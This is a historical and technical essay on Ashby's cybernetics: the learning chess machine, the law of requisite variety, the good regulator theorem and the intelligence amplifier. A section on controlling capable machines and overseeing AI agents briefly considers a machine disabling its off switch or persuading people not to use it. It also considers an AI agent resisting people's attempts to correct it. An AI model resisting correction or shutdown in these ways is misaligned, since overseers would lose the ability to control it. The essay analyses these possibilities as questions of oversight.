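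Ashby had been working towards the article for some time. *Chess*, a page from the online version of his index to his journal, lists entries from 1951 on "super" moves, on the number of chess positions, and on both chess and evolution as "information amplifiers". In another entry from that year, he notes that eliminating wrong moves at chess "may eliminate too much", which is the central difficulty in the argument.

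Suppose a mediocre player designs the machine and gives it rules for rejecting bad moves, so that it doesn't waste time on them. His rules are only as good as his understanding of chess. They reject many blunders, but also some excellent moves that look to him like blunders. A beginner, for example, might forbid the machine to give up a rook for a bishop or knight. This trade loses 2 points on Shannon's scale, and looking three moves ahead may show no compensation. But strong players sometimes make it for a lasting advantage in position. In 1953 Tigran Petrosian, a future world champion, put a rook where Samuel Reshevsky's bishop could take it, and saved a difficult game. A machine with the beginner's rule would never have examined the move, however many games it played.

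The designer cannot correct this by thinking harder, because he does not know which of his rules are wrong. Ashby concluded that the machine's candidate rules had to come from somewhere other than the designer's judgement, and he proposed a random source, such as a Geiger counter beside a radioactive sample. The machine would use the source's output to form rules of play. Most would be absurd, but they would not be limited to what a mediocre player thinks sensible, so they could include a master's rules.

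Like the perfected homeostat of Ashby's 1948 article, the machine would then play, drop the rules that lost and keep the ones that won. The designer would need only a beginner's knowledge of how the pieces move and what counts as checkmate. He would not have to know why the surviving rules were good, and might not understand them if he saw them. Ashby again had natural selection in mind, which produces well-adapted animals from random mutations.

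A machine with nothing but its designer's rules might still outplay him when both look equally far ahead, because people do not always follow their own advice. A tired player may forget to protect his king even when he knows he should, while a machine will apply the rule every time. One premise of Ashby's argument is therefore too strong, and the argument works better as a claim about the quality of the rules. A machine limited to its designer's understanding may apply it more consistently than he does, but it cannot correct a mistake in it.

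Winning also has an advantage over the criteria that Shannon and Slater discussed. It is the actual aim of chess rather than a substitute for it, so Turing's objection about the shirts does not apply. But the machine receives the result only once a game, after perhaps forty moves, and the result does not show which moves were good.

### The objection from New York

Ashby presented the argument at the ninth Macy conference in New York in March 1952, where he also presented the homeostat. Going by the page numbers in Asaro's bibliography, the homeostat session fills 36 pages of the published transactions and the chess session only four. Julian Bigelow, Wiener's wartime collaborator, objected to the random source, as did Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later became President Kennedy's science adviser. They replied that randomness adds no information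 and that a machine searching the possibilities systematically would do just as well.

Whether randomness adds information depends on what the information is about. A random source produces a lot of information by Shannon's measure, which is called entropy. Twenty tosses of a fair coin produce 20 bits, but someone who reads the results learns nothing about which rules lead to good chess. Information theorists use a different quantity, mutual information, for how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the mutual information between the coin tosses and good chess is zero. Ashby could fairly call the Geiger counter a source of information, and Bigelow and Wiesner could fairly answer that it supplied none that the machine needed.

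William Hick, a club member, made a similar objection. He denied that random processes, including mutations in evolution, can be a source of information, and he argued the point in the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science. He had doubted since 1947 whether Ashby's random changes would reliably lead to stability. On 6 November 1952 he spoke to the club on the design of randomizing devices, the same evening Grey Walter discussed Ashby's book. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of the mathematical theory of natural selection and Wiener's host in England in 1947, also joined the debate in the journal in 1952.

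Natural selection is a good test of Hick's objection, since everyone in the debate agreed that evolution had produced well-designed animals without a designer. Mutations occur whether or not they help. With mutation alone, a species would accumulate changes without becoming better suited to its surroundings. The surroundings have their effect when some animals breed and others do not. If half the offspring in each generation fail to breed because their genes suit the surroundings less well, their failure supplies at most one bit per generation about which genes are suitable. Hick was right about mutation alone, and Ashby was right that mutation and selection together can produce a design that nobody had specified.

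The argument continued for at least another year. *Ashby, W R*, a Wellcome Collection catalogue entry for a file in the Ratio Club's papers, lists a May 1953 exchange about the chess article.

### Twenty bits

To put numbers on the dispute, suppose that a machine's style of play depends on 20 two-position switches. One switch might control whether the machine ever gives up a rook for a bishop, and another whether it moves its king to safety early. The switches have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Suppose also that exactly one combination always beats the designer, that the others always lose to him, and that he has no idea which one wins. He needs 20 bits of information to identify it, since log₂ 1,048,576 is 20.

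Every game ends in a win or a loss, so it supplies at most one bit of information. The machine must therefore play at least 20 games on average to find the right combination, whatever its design. It can manage with 20 only if each result rules out half of the remaining combinations. This would be possible if the machine could test each switch separately, with a win showing that the switch was right and a loss showing that it was wrong. But by assumption every combination except one loses, so a machine with 19 switches right gets the same result as one with none right.

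It can then only try one combination after another. The chance of winning the first game is about one in a million, so the designer can be nearly certain of a loss and learns almost nothing from it. On average, the game provides about 0.00002 bits of information. The following figures assume that each game takes ten minutes and that play continues day and night.

| How the machine searches | Average number of games | Time |
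|---|---|---|
| Every result rules out half the combinations | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| It tries the combinations in order, without repeats | About 524,000 | 10 years |
| It picks combinations at random and may repeat itself | About 1,049,000 | 20 years |

Bigelow and Wiesner were right about the random source, and could have added that working through the list in order takes half as long as picking at random, because a machine that picks at random can repeat candidates it has already tried. Chance can still help where an orderly search would get stuck, as Turing had pointed out, but Ashby did not need it. He needed candidates that the designer's taste had not already filtered, and a machine that counts through the switch positions from 0 to 1,048,575 will try the rook sacrifice just as one driven by a Geiger counter would.

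The part of Ashby's argument about wins and losses still holds. At the beginning the designer does not know which combination is good, and at the end the machine has it. The 20 bits came from the results of the games, not from the designer or the order in which the machine tried the combinations. The designer did not need to know what the results would be to build a machine that could receive them and act on them.

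The example overstates the difficulty in one respect, because Ashby's machine needs only rules that are better than its designer's, not the best ones. If 1,024 of the million combinations would do, the designer lacks only 10 bits, and even trying combinations at random takes about a thousand games. But the example also leaves out some difficulties. Real results depend partly on luck and on the opponent's mistakes, so a machine may have to play many games to learn whether a rule is any good. If it plays only its designer, it may also find rules that exploit his bad habits but fail against everybody else, and so outplay him while remaining a poor player.

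The largest difficulty is the number of switches. Twenty is very few for a chess strategy. With forty, and still only one good combination, blind trial in order would take about 550 billion games, or ten million years at ten minutes each. Ashby had met the same problem with the homeostat, and there too the solution was to solve parts of the problem separately. In the index to his journal, under 1961, he noted that knowing the goal, and especially intermediate goals, can cut the time of a search "fabulously". For a chess player, an intermediate goal might be winning a pawn. But a designer who tells the machine to win pawns is again giving it his own criterion, with the risk Turing had described. The machine needs some guidance before the game ends if it is to learn quickly, but guidance from a mediocre player can mislead it.

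### Draughts, Go and learning from oneself

Turing took up the question in 1953, in a chapter on games for the popular book *Faster than Thought*. He compared the belief that nobody can write a program that plays better than he does with the belief that no animal can swallow another heavier than itself. Both sound as though they must have a neat proof, and ordinary experience supports them, but as far as he knew both were false. He thought that speed alone disproved the one about chess, since a machine might look a move further ahead than a person could in the same time. Ashby had ruled out that answer. But Turing also suggested that a program could improve without a Geiger counter, by trying out variations in its method of play, such as different values for the pieces, and adopting whichever gave the best results.

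Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a draughts program that learned from play, and published the results in 1959. The program scored a position by adding up features of the board, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, and the program set the weights itself by playing against a copy of itself. After each move, one copy compared its immediate score for a position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead, and adjusted its weights to bring the two closer. If that copy won often enough, the other adopted its weights. Samuel reported that after 8 to 10 hours of play, a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it.

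This was the first good evidence for Ashby's main claim, though it did not quite meet his terms. The program could search much faster than Samuel, so it did not win on judgement alone, and Samuel had supplied the list of features. The way it learned supported the view of Ashby's critics, because it changed its weights by calculation and seldom by anything like chance. It also compared its own scores at every move instead of waiting for the end of the game, so it learned many times from each game where Ashby's machine would have learned once.

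Samuel did not believe that his program had exceeded him in any important sense. In a reply to Wiener in 1960, he wrote that a machine has no will and produces only what people have put into it. The program's weights did follow from its instructions, as the digits of π follow from a program that prints them. But Samuel could not have supplied the weights himself, so he had to let the program find them by playing.

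AlphaGo Zero, a program published in 2017 by the London company DeepMind, came closer to Ashby's conditions. It learned the board game Go from the rules and from games against itself, without studying human games. It normally looks ahead, but its developers also tested the neural network that judges positions without any look-ahead. The network alone rated 3,055, on a scale where a higher number means a stronger player. An earlier DeepMind program that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil had rated 3,144 with look-ahead. A system that plays at about that level without looking ahead could outplay nearly anyone who worked on it, and must do so by judgement. AlphaGo Zero did use randomness in training to vary its moves, but a computer can generate suitable "random" numbers from a fixed formula, as Bigelow and Wiesner would have expected.

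Learning by self-play complicates the idea that the missing information comes from outside. Ashby's machine could have played strangers who knew things its designer did not, but AlphaGo Zero played only itself. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine which strategies win. AlphaGo Zero's developers knew the same rules they gave the program, but they had not worked out the consequences, which the program did over 29 million games. Gold had told Ashby in 1950 that a very short specification can produce something very complicated, and self-play showed that it can also produce something very good, given enough computation and a clear test of winning.

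## 1956: the law of requisite variety and the limits of control

Ashby and his critics had disagreed about where a chess machine gets the information it needs to play well. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) asked more generally how much information anything needs to keep something else under control. He wrote the book at Barnwood House for biologists who knew only elementary algebra. Its aim, according to the preface, was to find principles for restoring normal function to a patient "of fearful complexity". One chapter contains the law of requisite variety, which limits how well any regulator can perform. Some writers on AI now cite the law as a reason people may be unable to control what they build.

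### Variety

Variety is the number of distinguishable states a thing can take. A list of twelve letters that contains only a's, b's and c's has a variety of three. The number also depends on the observer. A semaphore with two arms that can each take eight positions has 64 combinations, but a distant observer who cannot tell the arms apart can distinguish only 36.

Ashby often expressed variety as a logarithm, in bits, so that varieties add where the numbers of possibilities would multiply. In one of his exercises, a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart but not their sex, while his wife can tell their sex but not their breed. He distinguishes 3 bits and she distinguishes 1, so together they distinguish 4 bits, or 16 kinds of chick.

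A system often has less variety than its parts would allow. The three lamps of a British traffic signal could show eight combinations, but the signal uses only four. Ashby called this a constraint and pointed out that prediction depends on it. An anti-aircraft predictor, for example, would be useless against an aircraft that could jump to any point in the sky.

### The game between disturbance and regulator

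A regulator is anything that keeps essential variables within their limits in spite of disturbances. Thermostats, automatic pilots and cyclists are regulators, and so was the homeostat. Some regulation is passive, such as the protection a living tortoise's shell gives against many kinds of blow and bite without changing. A fencer without armour has to regulate actively, by seeing each thrust coming and parrying it. Good regulation of either kind stops information about the disturbances from reaching the essential variables. Somebody in a perfectly air-conditioned room, for instance, cannot tell from its temperature whether it is hot outside.

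Ashby analysed active regulation as a game between two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator, using a table of outcomes. D picks a row, then R sees D's choice and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome. R's goal is to keep the outcome the same, or within an acceptable set, whatever D does.

Ashby filled his tables with letters, but the table below uses room temperatures to make the idea easier to follow. The weather determines the row, which shows how warm the room would be without heating. The heater determines the column by adding 0, 2 or 4 degrees.

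| Weather (room temperature without heating) | Heater off | Heater low | Heater high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 12°C | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| 14°C | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| 16°C | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| 18°C | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| 20°C | 20 | 22 | 24 |

The heater can restrict the room to two temperatures, but not to one. It produces 14°C in the three coldest kinds of weather by running on high, on low and not at all, and 20°C in the three warmest in the same way. On any one setting, each kind of weather gives a different temperature, so no column of the table contains the same temperature twice. A temperature can therefore appear only once in each of the three columns, which covers at most three of the six kinds of weather.

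The same reasoning works for any table with *r* rows and *c* columns, provided that no outcome appears twice in the same column. R then cannot keep the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*.

In this proof, R knows D's move before responding, an advantage that many real regulators lack. Ashby noted that the thermostat of a water-bath cannot detect somebody coming with a cold flask, and responds only when the water begins to cool. A regulator that relies on negative feedback needs some error to act on, so it cannot keep the error at zero.

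Even with that advantage, R cannot always reach the limit. Ashby's main example has nine rows and three columns, so R must allow at least three outcomes, but with that table R cannot get below five. One row has the same letter in all three columns, and that letter appears nowhere else, so R has to accept it as an extra outcome.

### The law in bits

With variety in bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

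V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of R's responses, and V(E) the variety of the outcomes. If a room is exposed to six kinds of weather, a variety of 2.58 bits, and its heater has three settings, a variety of 1.58 bits, then the room's temperature has a variety of at least 1 bit, or two temperatures. The heater would need at least six settings to keep the room at a single temperature.

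These counts give rare and common disturbances equal weight. Ashby also proved a version that uses Shannon's entropy, H, which depends on how often each possibility occurs. H(D), H(R) and H(E) are the entropies of the disturbances, responses and outcomes. H(R|D) is the uncertainty about R's response that remains once the disturbance is known. In place of the rule against repeats in a column, Ashby assumed that H(E|R) is at least H(D|R), which means that when only R's response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance.

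The proof takes three steps:

1. The joint entropy of D and R is the same whichever comes first, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).
2. By the assumption, H(R) + H(D|R) is no more than H(R) + H(E|R), which is the joint entropy of R and E.
3. A joint entropy is never more than the sum of its parts, so H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E).

Rearranging gives H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). If R always responds to the same disturbance in the same way, H(R|D) is zero, so H(E) is at least H(D) − H(R). Suppose the coldest weather in the table occurs half the time and the other five kinds a tenth of the time each. H(D) is then 2.16 bits instead of 2.58. The two-temperature strategy has an H(R) of 1.37 bits, so its H(E) must be at least 0.79 bits, and it is 0.88 bits.

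For regulators, Ashby's formula also supports Bigelow, Wiesner and Hick in the dispute about the Geiger counter in his chess machine. H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between response and disturbance. If R chooses its responses by tossing coins, H(R) may rise, but H(R|D) rises by at least as much, so the limit does not fall.

### Regulators as communication channels

The regulator R can respond to a disturbance only if information about the disturbance passes through it. Ashby concluded that R's capacity as a communication channel limits how much it can regulate, and he matched this limit to Shannon's theorem about correcting noise. Suppose a line carries equal numbers of 0s and 1s and gets one symbol in a hundred wrong. An observer who can see both ends could send corrections along a second line. Shannon proved that the second line must carry at least 81 bits for every thousand symbols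 to identify the ten or so errors. With less capacity, some errors will remain. In Ashby's version, the disturbance is the noise, the regulator is the correction line, and the message is a constant, since the aim is to keep the outcome the same.

Several of his exercises apply this to people. In one, a ship's bridge can signal one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and set the rudder to one of fifty positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits a second. This rate is normally enough to keep a ship safe, so it gives a rough upper limit on the disturbances a ship meets.

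Another exercise concerns a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers can bring him 576,000 bits a day, under 6 per cent of what he would need for complete regulation, and he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. He may still win, because many of the enemy's possible manoeuvres will make no difference to the battle.

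### What the law does not say

Ashby summed up his result in the phrase "variety can destroy variety", but a controller does not always need as many responses as there are disturbances. One of his own tables has five rows for the disturbances and four columns for the responses of the controller, R, and the goal is outcome *a*. One column has *a* in four of the rows, and another has it in the remaining row, so R can always get *a* with just two responses. The theorem does not apply to this table because outcomes repeat within a column.

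Ashby extended the law to cover cases where one response gives the same outcome for several disturbances, so that they need no separate responses. If an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the limit becomes V(D) − log₂ *k* − V(R). If the room had thicker walls, so that on any one setting each temperature occurred in two kinds of weather, *k* would be 2, the limit would fall from 1 bit to zero, and three settings might be enough to keep the room at one temperature. The walls would block part of the disturbance without receiving any information, as the tortoise's shell does.

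The law also doesn't account for how good or bad the outcomes are. The heater's two-temperature strategy leaves the room at 14°C in half the kinds of weather. If the people in the room want 20°C, the heater should run on high in the three coldest kinds, giving 14, 16 and 18°C, and produce 20°C in the rest. The room then has four possible temperatures instead of two, and nobody is worse off. A safety system that allows many small nuisances but no disasters may likewise be better than one with less variety in its outcomes.

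Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it is about the ways one can fill in a table. No invention can overturn it, but only observation can show whether a real situation meets its conditions. Without that observation, an argument that cites the law is not supported by it.

### The good regulator theorem

People often cite the law alongside a different theorem, which Conant and Ashby presented in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). Under this theorem, a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. Ashby had recommended that term to Craik in 1944, and with the theorem he and Conant returned to Craik's idea of small-scale models in the brain.

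The law concerns how many responses a regulator has, and the theorem concerns how it matches them to circumstances. A heater with six settings has enough variety to keep the room at one temperature, but it will fail if somebody wires them in the wrong order. A heater with only three settings will fail even with a perfect weather forecast. A regulator can meet either requirement without the other, so it is clearer to treat them as separate, although Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* calls the theorem a stronger version of the law.

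The 1970 title also claims more than the theorem proves. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that the theorem covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity, and that researchers have built many artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. They call an agent a good regulator if it and its surroundings can start in some set of acceptable states and never leave it. They then prove, as a replacement for the 1970 theorem, that an observer can always interpret such an agent's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, which the agent updates consistently in response to what it senses.

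These beliefs may be trivial, and a different observer might attribute different ones. An observer would attribute to a tortoise's shell a single belief that never changed. Virgo and colleagues' theorem therefore applies to every good regulator, but it gives little support to the claim that an overseer must understand in detail what it oversees. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) instead treats both the regulator and the world as computer programs.

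### Controlling a more capable machine

Ashby applied the law to dictators. He wrote that, according to the law, Hitler's power of regulation was "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly said that he had total control over Germany. Ashby added that the future would have to test this claim, and that the claim's chief virtue for the moment was to be exact. The estimate is reasonable for disturbances that Hitler had to deal with personally, one at a time. It is a poor guide to the harm he could do, because a ban on a newspaper requires no separate decision for each reader, and an order to start a war takes very few bits.

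Ashby also drew a more encouraging conclusion by separating the regulator, R, from a controller, C, who chooses the target. R takes its target from C and counters the disturbances. If R is perfect, C has complete control over the outcome without needing to know the disturbances. Someone who sets a thermostat to one of four temperatures supplies 2 bits of information, however much the weather changes. By the same reasoning, a person could control a much more capable machine, provided that it pursues the target he gives it. Ashby did not discuss such a machine in this chapter, although the book ends with a proposal for amplifying intelligence.

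Later readers have used the law to argue that people may fail to control capable machines. In these arguments the machine takes the place of D, and its behaviour is the disturbance that people have to regulate. The law implies that some harm will get through if the machine has more kinds of harmful behaviour than people have responses, but only if each kind needs its own response.

An off switch that always works breaks this condition. In Ashby's table it would be a column with the same outcome in every row, so a single response would defeat every move by D. Turing assumed such a switch in his 1951 radio talk, but the people in Ashby's 1948 story give theirs up. A capable machine might also disable the switch or persuade people not to use it. The law cannot be used to predict whether it would succeed, because that depends on what is in the table.

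Another detail of the 1948 story fits the law better. To find the few directives that made the planning machine independent, someone would have had to read and judge every directive it issued, and a person can judge only a limited number in a day. This limit is a shortage of channel capacity, which Ashby had described eight years before he published the law, though he did not connect the two in this chapter.

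### Overseeing AI agents

Companies now face a similar problem with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as answering customers or changing files with little supervision. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, use the law to set a condition for overseeing them:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

G is the gain from tools that help the overseers, such as software that summarises the agents' actions and passes on only the unusual cases. Telukunta and colleagues want companies to check the condition for the busiest period, not the average, and to refuse to deploy agents that fail it. They argue that without such tools a human overseer is there only for show, even if the company formally meets the European Union AI Act's requirement for human oversight.

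Human overseers will fall behind AI agents if the variety of their responses is fixed while the variety of the agents' behaviour grows very quickly with the number of agents and the tools they can use. Ten agents can interact in 45 pairs, and a hundred in 4,950. A company that makes agents easier to deploy would then outgrow its ability to oversee them unless it improved its oversight tools at the same rate.

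Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which one in a thousand is harmful, independently of the others. Identifying the harmful ones takes about 1,140 bits of information a day. A reviewer who makes 200 yes-or-no decisions a day supplies at most 200 bits, so he cannot stop every harmful action and allow every harmless one. If software tools narrowed the actions to 200 suspicious ones and missed nothing, he could check them all. But most of the information would then come from the software, and the company's safety would depend mainly on whether the software had missed anything. Telukunta and colleagues recognise part of this problem, since they want companies to test and measure the oversight system as well as the agents.

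Their condition is hard to apply because V(agents), like the variety of the semaphore, depends on which behaviours the observer treats as different. It also depends on constraints among the agents, and many behaviours may need no response. The paper's three empirical studies usefully classify published failures, software tools and company deployments, but they do not measure variety.

Telukunta and colleagues also state the law in terms of entropy, but this version sets no requirement. H(O), the entropy of the oversight system, must be at least H(A) − H(A|O), where H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour and H(A|O) is what remains of it once the overseer's behaviour is known. The difference is the mutual information between agents and overseer, which can never exceed H(O), so every overseer satisfies the condition, even one who does nothing.

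Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, use the law more broadly, making requisite variety one of four conditions for people to be in control of what they care about. The others are being able to set and change goals, having a working process for sensing, deciding and acting, and keeping the goals of a system's parts aligned with those of the whole. They argue that AI can upset the balance both by reducing the variety of human organisations and by increasing the variety of what those organisations have to deal with.

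Their example of reduced variety is the payments company Klarna, which gave two thirds of its customer service chats to an AI assistant and cut its staff. The assistant dealt with routine questions quickly, but service in unusual cases got worse, and Klarna began hiring people again. This fits the law well, since unusual cases are the ones that need a response of their own. For increased variety, Chin and colleagues cite courts facing fake evidence, which is easy to produce with AI but hard to check. In the extreme case, they write, AI could add more variety than any human system can handle, and people would then lose control of things they care about even if no machine had taken control.

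Chin and colleagues use "variety" loosely, to mean capacity of almost any kind. They say, for instance, that a heating system too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, when it really lacks power. In Ashby's sense, a heater that can only be on or off has 1 bit of variety however hot it gets, and he took the supply of energy for granted. The failures they describe are real, but Ashby's theorem supports only the conclusions that depend on counting distinguishable responses.

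*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the narrower claim that a single audit, if it is the only oversight of a group of agents, acts once while the agents go on producing new behaviour. The paper rightly presents this as a qualitative application of the law, not a proof, because one audit could still lead to a lasting restriction. Removing the agents' access to the company's bank account, for example, would prevent many later problems without further decisions.

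The law can also apply with the roles reversed. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), the AI agent is the regulator and its surroundings supply the disturbances. If the agent pursued a target that people did not want, their attempts to correct it would be among those disturbances. The law would then limit how many of these attempts the agent could resist, again if each needed a different response.

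## 1956: Ashby's intelligence amplifier

The law of requisite variety limits what a regulator of fixed capacity can do. In the last two chapters of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby argued that designers can build a regulator with a larger capacity than their own, so their limits need not prevent people from ever managing something as complicated as a national economy. He thought designers might also be able to build machines more intelligent than themselves.

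Ashby developed the idea in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", a paper in the collection *Automata Studies* (1956). Claude Shannon edited the volume with John McCarthy, the American mathematician who had recently coined the term "artificial intelligence". MacKay and Uttley of the Ratio Club also contributed papers. Ashby wrote that people had built a civilisation they did not understand, and that it was getting out of hand. He argued that looking for cleverer people to run it would not help much, since intelligence tests found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He wanted to use machines to make up for people's limited intelligence, as they had already done for their limited strength. By 1953 his journal had an entry headed "Million I.Q. engine".

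### Problem solving as selection

Ashby treated solving a problem as selecting from a set of possibilities. Working out how many apples John has in his sack means picking one number from all the possible numbers. In one intelligence test, a child had to explain how she would look for a ball lost in a field, which meant picking one of the few good paths from among many bad ones. Ashby concluded that "intellectual power" might be the same as "power of appropriate selection". If a sealed box kept giving correct answers to difficult questions, he wrote, we could hardly deny that its behaviour was highly intelligent.

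This definition lets one measure selection in bits, by how much it reduces variety. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits. Someone who makes a 2-bit choice and then a 3-bit choice still needs at least 0.7 bits more to be sure of a single card, however he arranges the choices.

In one of his exercises, Ashby asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. If the stamp consists of 15,000 dots, each with one of ten intensities, specifying it takes about 50,000 bits. But if the Queen chooses it from three designs submitted by her officials, she supplies only 1.6 bits. Both figures are correct because they measure choices from different sets. The Queen makes the final choice after other people have done nearly all the selecting.

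Ashby's definition leaves out the work of deciding what the possibilities are. A doctor who realises that a patient's stomach pains come from worry about money may not have picked this from any list. Ashby could reply that she picked it from a larger set, but a machine needs a way to produce the members of that set before it can choose among them.

### What an amplifier amplifies

Ashby defined an amplifier as something that gives out a lot of what it receives a little of. Most do this by controlling a reservoir. In one of his examples, a workman moves a lever that lets compressed air into a cylinder, and the air pushes with a thousand times the force he used. All the energy that lifts the load comes from the air, since the workman's energy all goes into moving the lever. Ashby compared the workman to a child who seems very strong but gets his father to do the lifting. The designer of a crane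 has to remember that it creates no energy, but the man who unloads ships with it can reasonably think that it makes him stronger.

Regulation can be amplified in the same sense. Suppose someone must correct the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day for a year, each time choosing between warming and cooling it. That makes 36,500 choices of one bit each. If he can build a thermostat by making choices worth 1,000 bits, he has amplified his regulation about 36 times. The extra information comes from the water, whose temperature determines each correction without the builder's involvement. He still has to choose the target temperature and make a thermostat that works. He also relies on the same kinds of disturbance recurring, since a thermostat would not be worth building for a single correction.

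Ashby pointed out that genes form a brain that becomes better than anything they could have specified in detail, and he proposed that people could now do the same deliberately. He did not suggest, as I. J. Good later did, that the resulting machine would then design a better one.

Ashby moves too quickly from selection to intelligence. A selector can complete its choice with help from almost anywhere, including chance. Ashby imagined a couple who narrow their choice of car to two models and then toss a coin. The coin supplies the missing bit, but it adds no information about which car is better. Bigelow and Wiesner had already made this objection to the random source in Ashby's chess machine. An intelligence amplifier therefore has to get that information by testing its answers.

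### A generator and a veto

As Principia Cybernetica Web notes, Ashby's amplifier typically has two separate systems. One generates possible answers, and the other rejects the bad ones.

Ashby used the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has thirteen symbols, to show how easy it is to generate a correct answer by chance. If each symbol could be any of fifty, there are 50¹³ possible strings, and picking one takes about 73 bits. A molecule of air turns left or right at each collision with another, and these turns can be read as 0s and 1s. Ashby calculated that the molecules in every cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. They also produce about 10²² other strings for each correct one.

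This part of the paper caught the attention of the American press. In 1956, TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* quoted Ashby's remark that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers". The reporter began by asking whether machines would ever be as intelligent as the brains that create them. According to the report, Ashby answered that they could at least amplify human intelligence, as a bulldozer's engine amplifies its driver's muscles. The report also mentioned problems too complex for the human brain, so readers could see that Ashby expected the machine to perform better than its designer. But because a driver steers the bulldozer, the comparison did not suggest the loss of control that Ashby had described in 1948.

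The rejecting system, or selector, works by veto. Two connected machines can come to rest together only if each is at rest under the conditions the other creates. A designer can therefore build a selector that comes to rest only when an answer meets his criterion. Until then it keeps disturbing the generator, which produces new answers. Ashby wrote that an imaginative observer could almost hear the selector repeating "no good, still no good" until something acceptable came up. The homeostat already worked this way, since its relays kept moving the uniselectors until the magnets settled.

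The amplifier depends on the whole machine settling. Ashby held that every isolated system with fixed laws moves towards equilibrium. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, considers this an overstatement, because some chaotic systems wander through nearly all their possible states and never settle. An engineer could avoid the problem by designing the selector to turn off the generator when it finds an acceptable answer.

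Ashby's example of a large problem was how to achieve an economy with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and an income of at least £500 a year for every family. The designer has to provide these three conditions, a way to check whether they hold, a source of possible policies, and enough time to try them, but does not need to know any policy that would work.

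Turing's objection to Slater's chess statistics, that a sign of success may be a poor goal, also applies to these conditions. A government could reduce unemployment by conscripting everyone without a job, and reduce recorded violent crime by telling the police to stop recording it. The amplifier would accept either policy if it met the conditions.

### How long the search takes

A selector that checked a billion random strings a second would take nearly 400,000 years, on average, to find the equation about sines and cosines. In his book, Ashby considered a much larger search, for one particular atom in the visible universe, which by his estimate contains about 10⁷³ atoms. A searcher who examined a million atoms a second would need more than 10⁵⁹ years. But if the searcher could ask which half of the universe contained the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, he would need only 243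 questions, which would take just over four minutes at one question a second.

This works only if something can answer a question about half the universe, and in most searches nothing can. A more practical method is to keep partial successes, which Ashby had proposed as a remedy for the homeostat's slow searches. He illustrated it with many separate parts that all have to succeed. The table below assumes a thousand parts, each with an even chance of success in any one second.

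| How the parts succeed | Average time |
|---|---|
| All thousand have to succeed in the same second | About 3 × 10²⁹³ years |
| One part tries at a time and keeps its success | About 33 minutes |
| All the parts try together and each keeps its success | About 11 seconds |

In the slowest case, all thousand parts must succeed in the same second, and the chance of that is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. When the parts take turns, each needs two seconds on average, or 2,000 seconds in total. When they all try together, about half of the remaining parts succeed every second, so after roughly ten seconds only one part is left.

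The same saving is possible in setting up a machine. Ashby imagined one with 50 controls that can each take 25 values, which gives about 10⁷⁰ combinations. If each control governs a separate part of the machine, the designer can find the right value for one control at a time. This takes 650 trials on average and never more than 1,250. Ashby called such a machine "reducible". The method works only if the designer can judge each part separately and changing one part does not spoil the others.

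### Minsky's objection

Marvin Minsky, an American mathematician who became a leader of artificial intelligence research, had also contributed to *Automata Studies*. In "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" (1961), he agreed that anyone who can check a proposed solution can in principle solve the problem by testing every possibility, but wrote that this always takes much too long to be practical. He wanted programs to direct their search, for example by recognising patterns and making plans.

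Minsky accepted that keeping partial successes could help direct a search. This is a form of hill-climbing, in which the searcher makes small changes and keeps the ones that improve the result. Minsky warned that hill-climbing requires some knowledge of how the possibilities are arranged. In many problems, most small changes make no difference and a few make a very large one. He called this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills of the American Southwest, because a searcher on the flat part cannot tell which direction leads up. The imagined chess machine with 20 switches has the same problem, since it loses with 19 correct settings just as it does with none.

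Ashby had already noted, in *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1953), that the brain can profit from any constraint in its environment, but can do no better than search at random without one. He and Minsky therefore agreed that an undirected search is a last resort. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby added that reducible systems are extremely common. He wrote that in a world without them, turning a page of his book might change the lights, move the table and alter the speed of the clock, and no organised form of life could survive.

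This reply shows that the world is reducible enough for people to live in it, but not that the problems for which they would want an intelligence amplifier are equally reducible, since people have probably already solved many of the problems that divide easily. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the opening chapter of Ashby's book, where he names the economy as an outstandingly complex system and explains that in many complex systems one cannot change a single factor without immediately changing others.

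Even when a problem can be divided, somebody has to discover how. The German army's Enigma machine had a plugboard with about 150 trillion settings, in addition to its wheels. The Bombe was practical because Turing and his colleague Gordon Welchman found a way to test the wheel positions without trying every plugboard setting. That discovery took more intelligence than running the machine did, and Ashby's amplifier had no special means of making such discoveries. Minsky's objection is therefore strong against the 1956 design, although it does not rule out that a better design could amplify intelligence.

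### The limits of any selector

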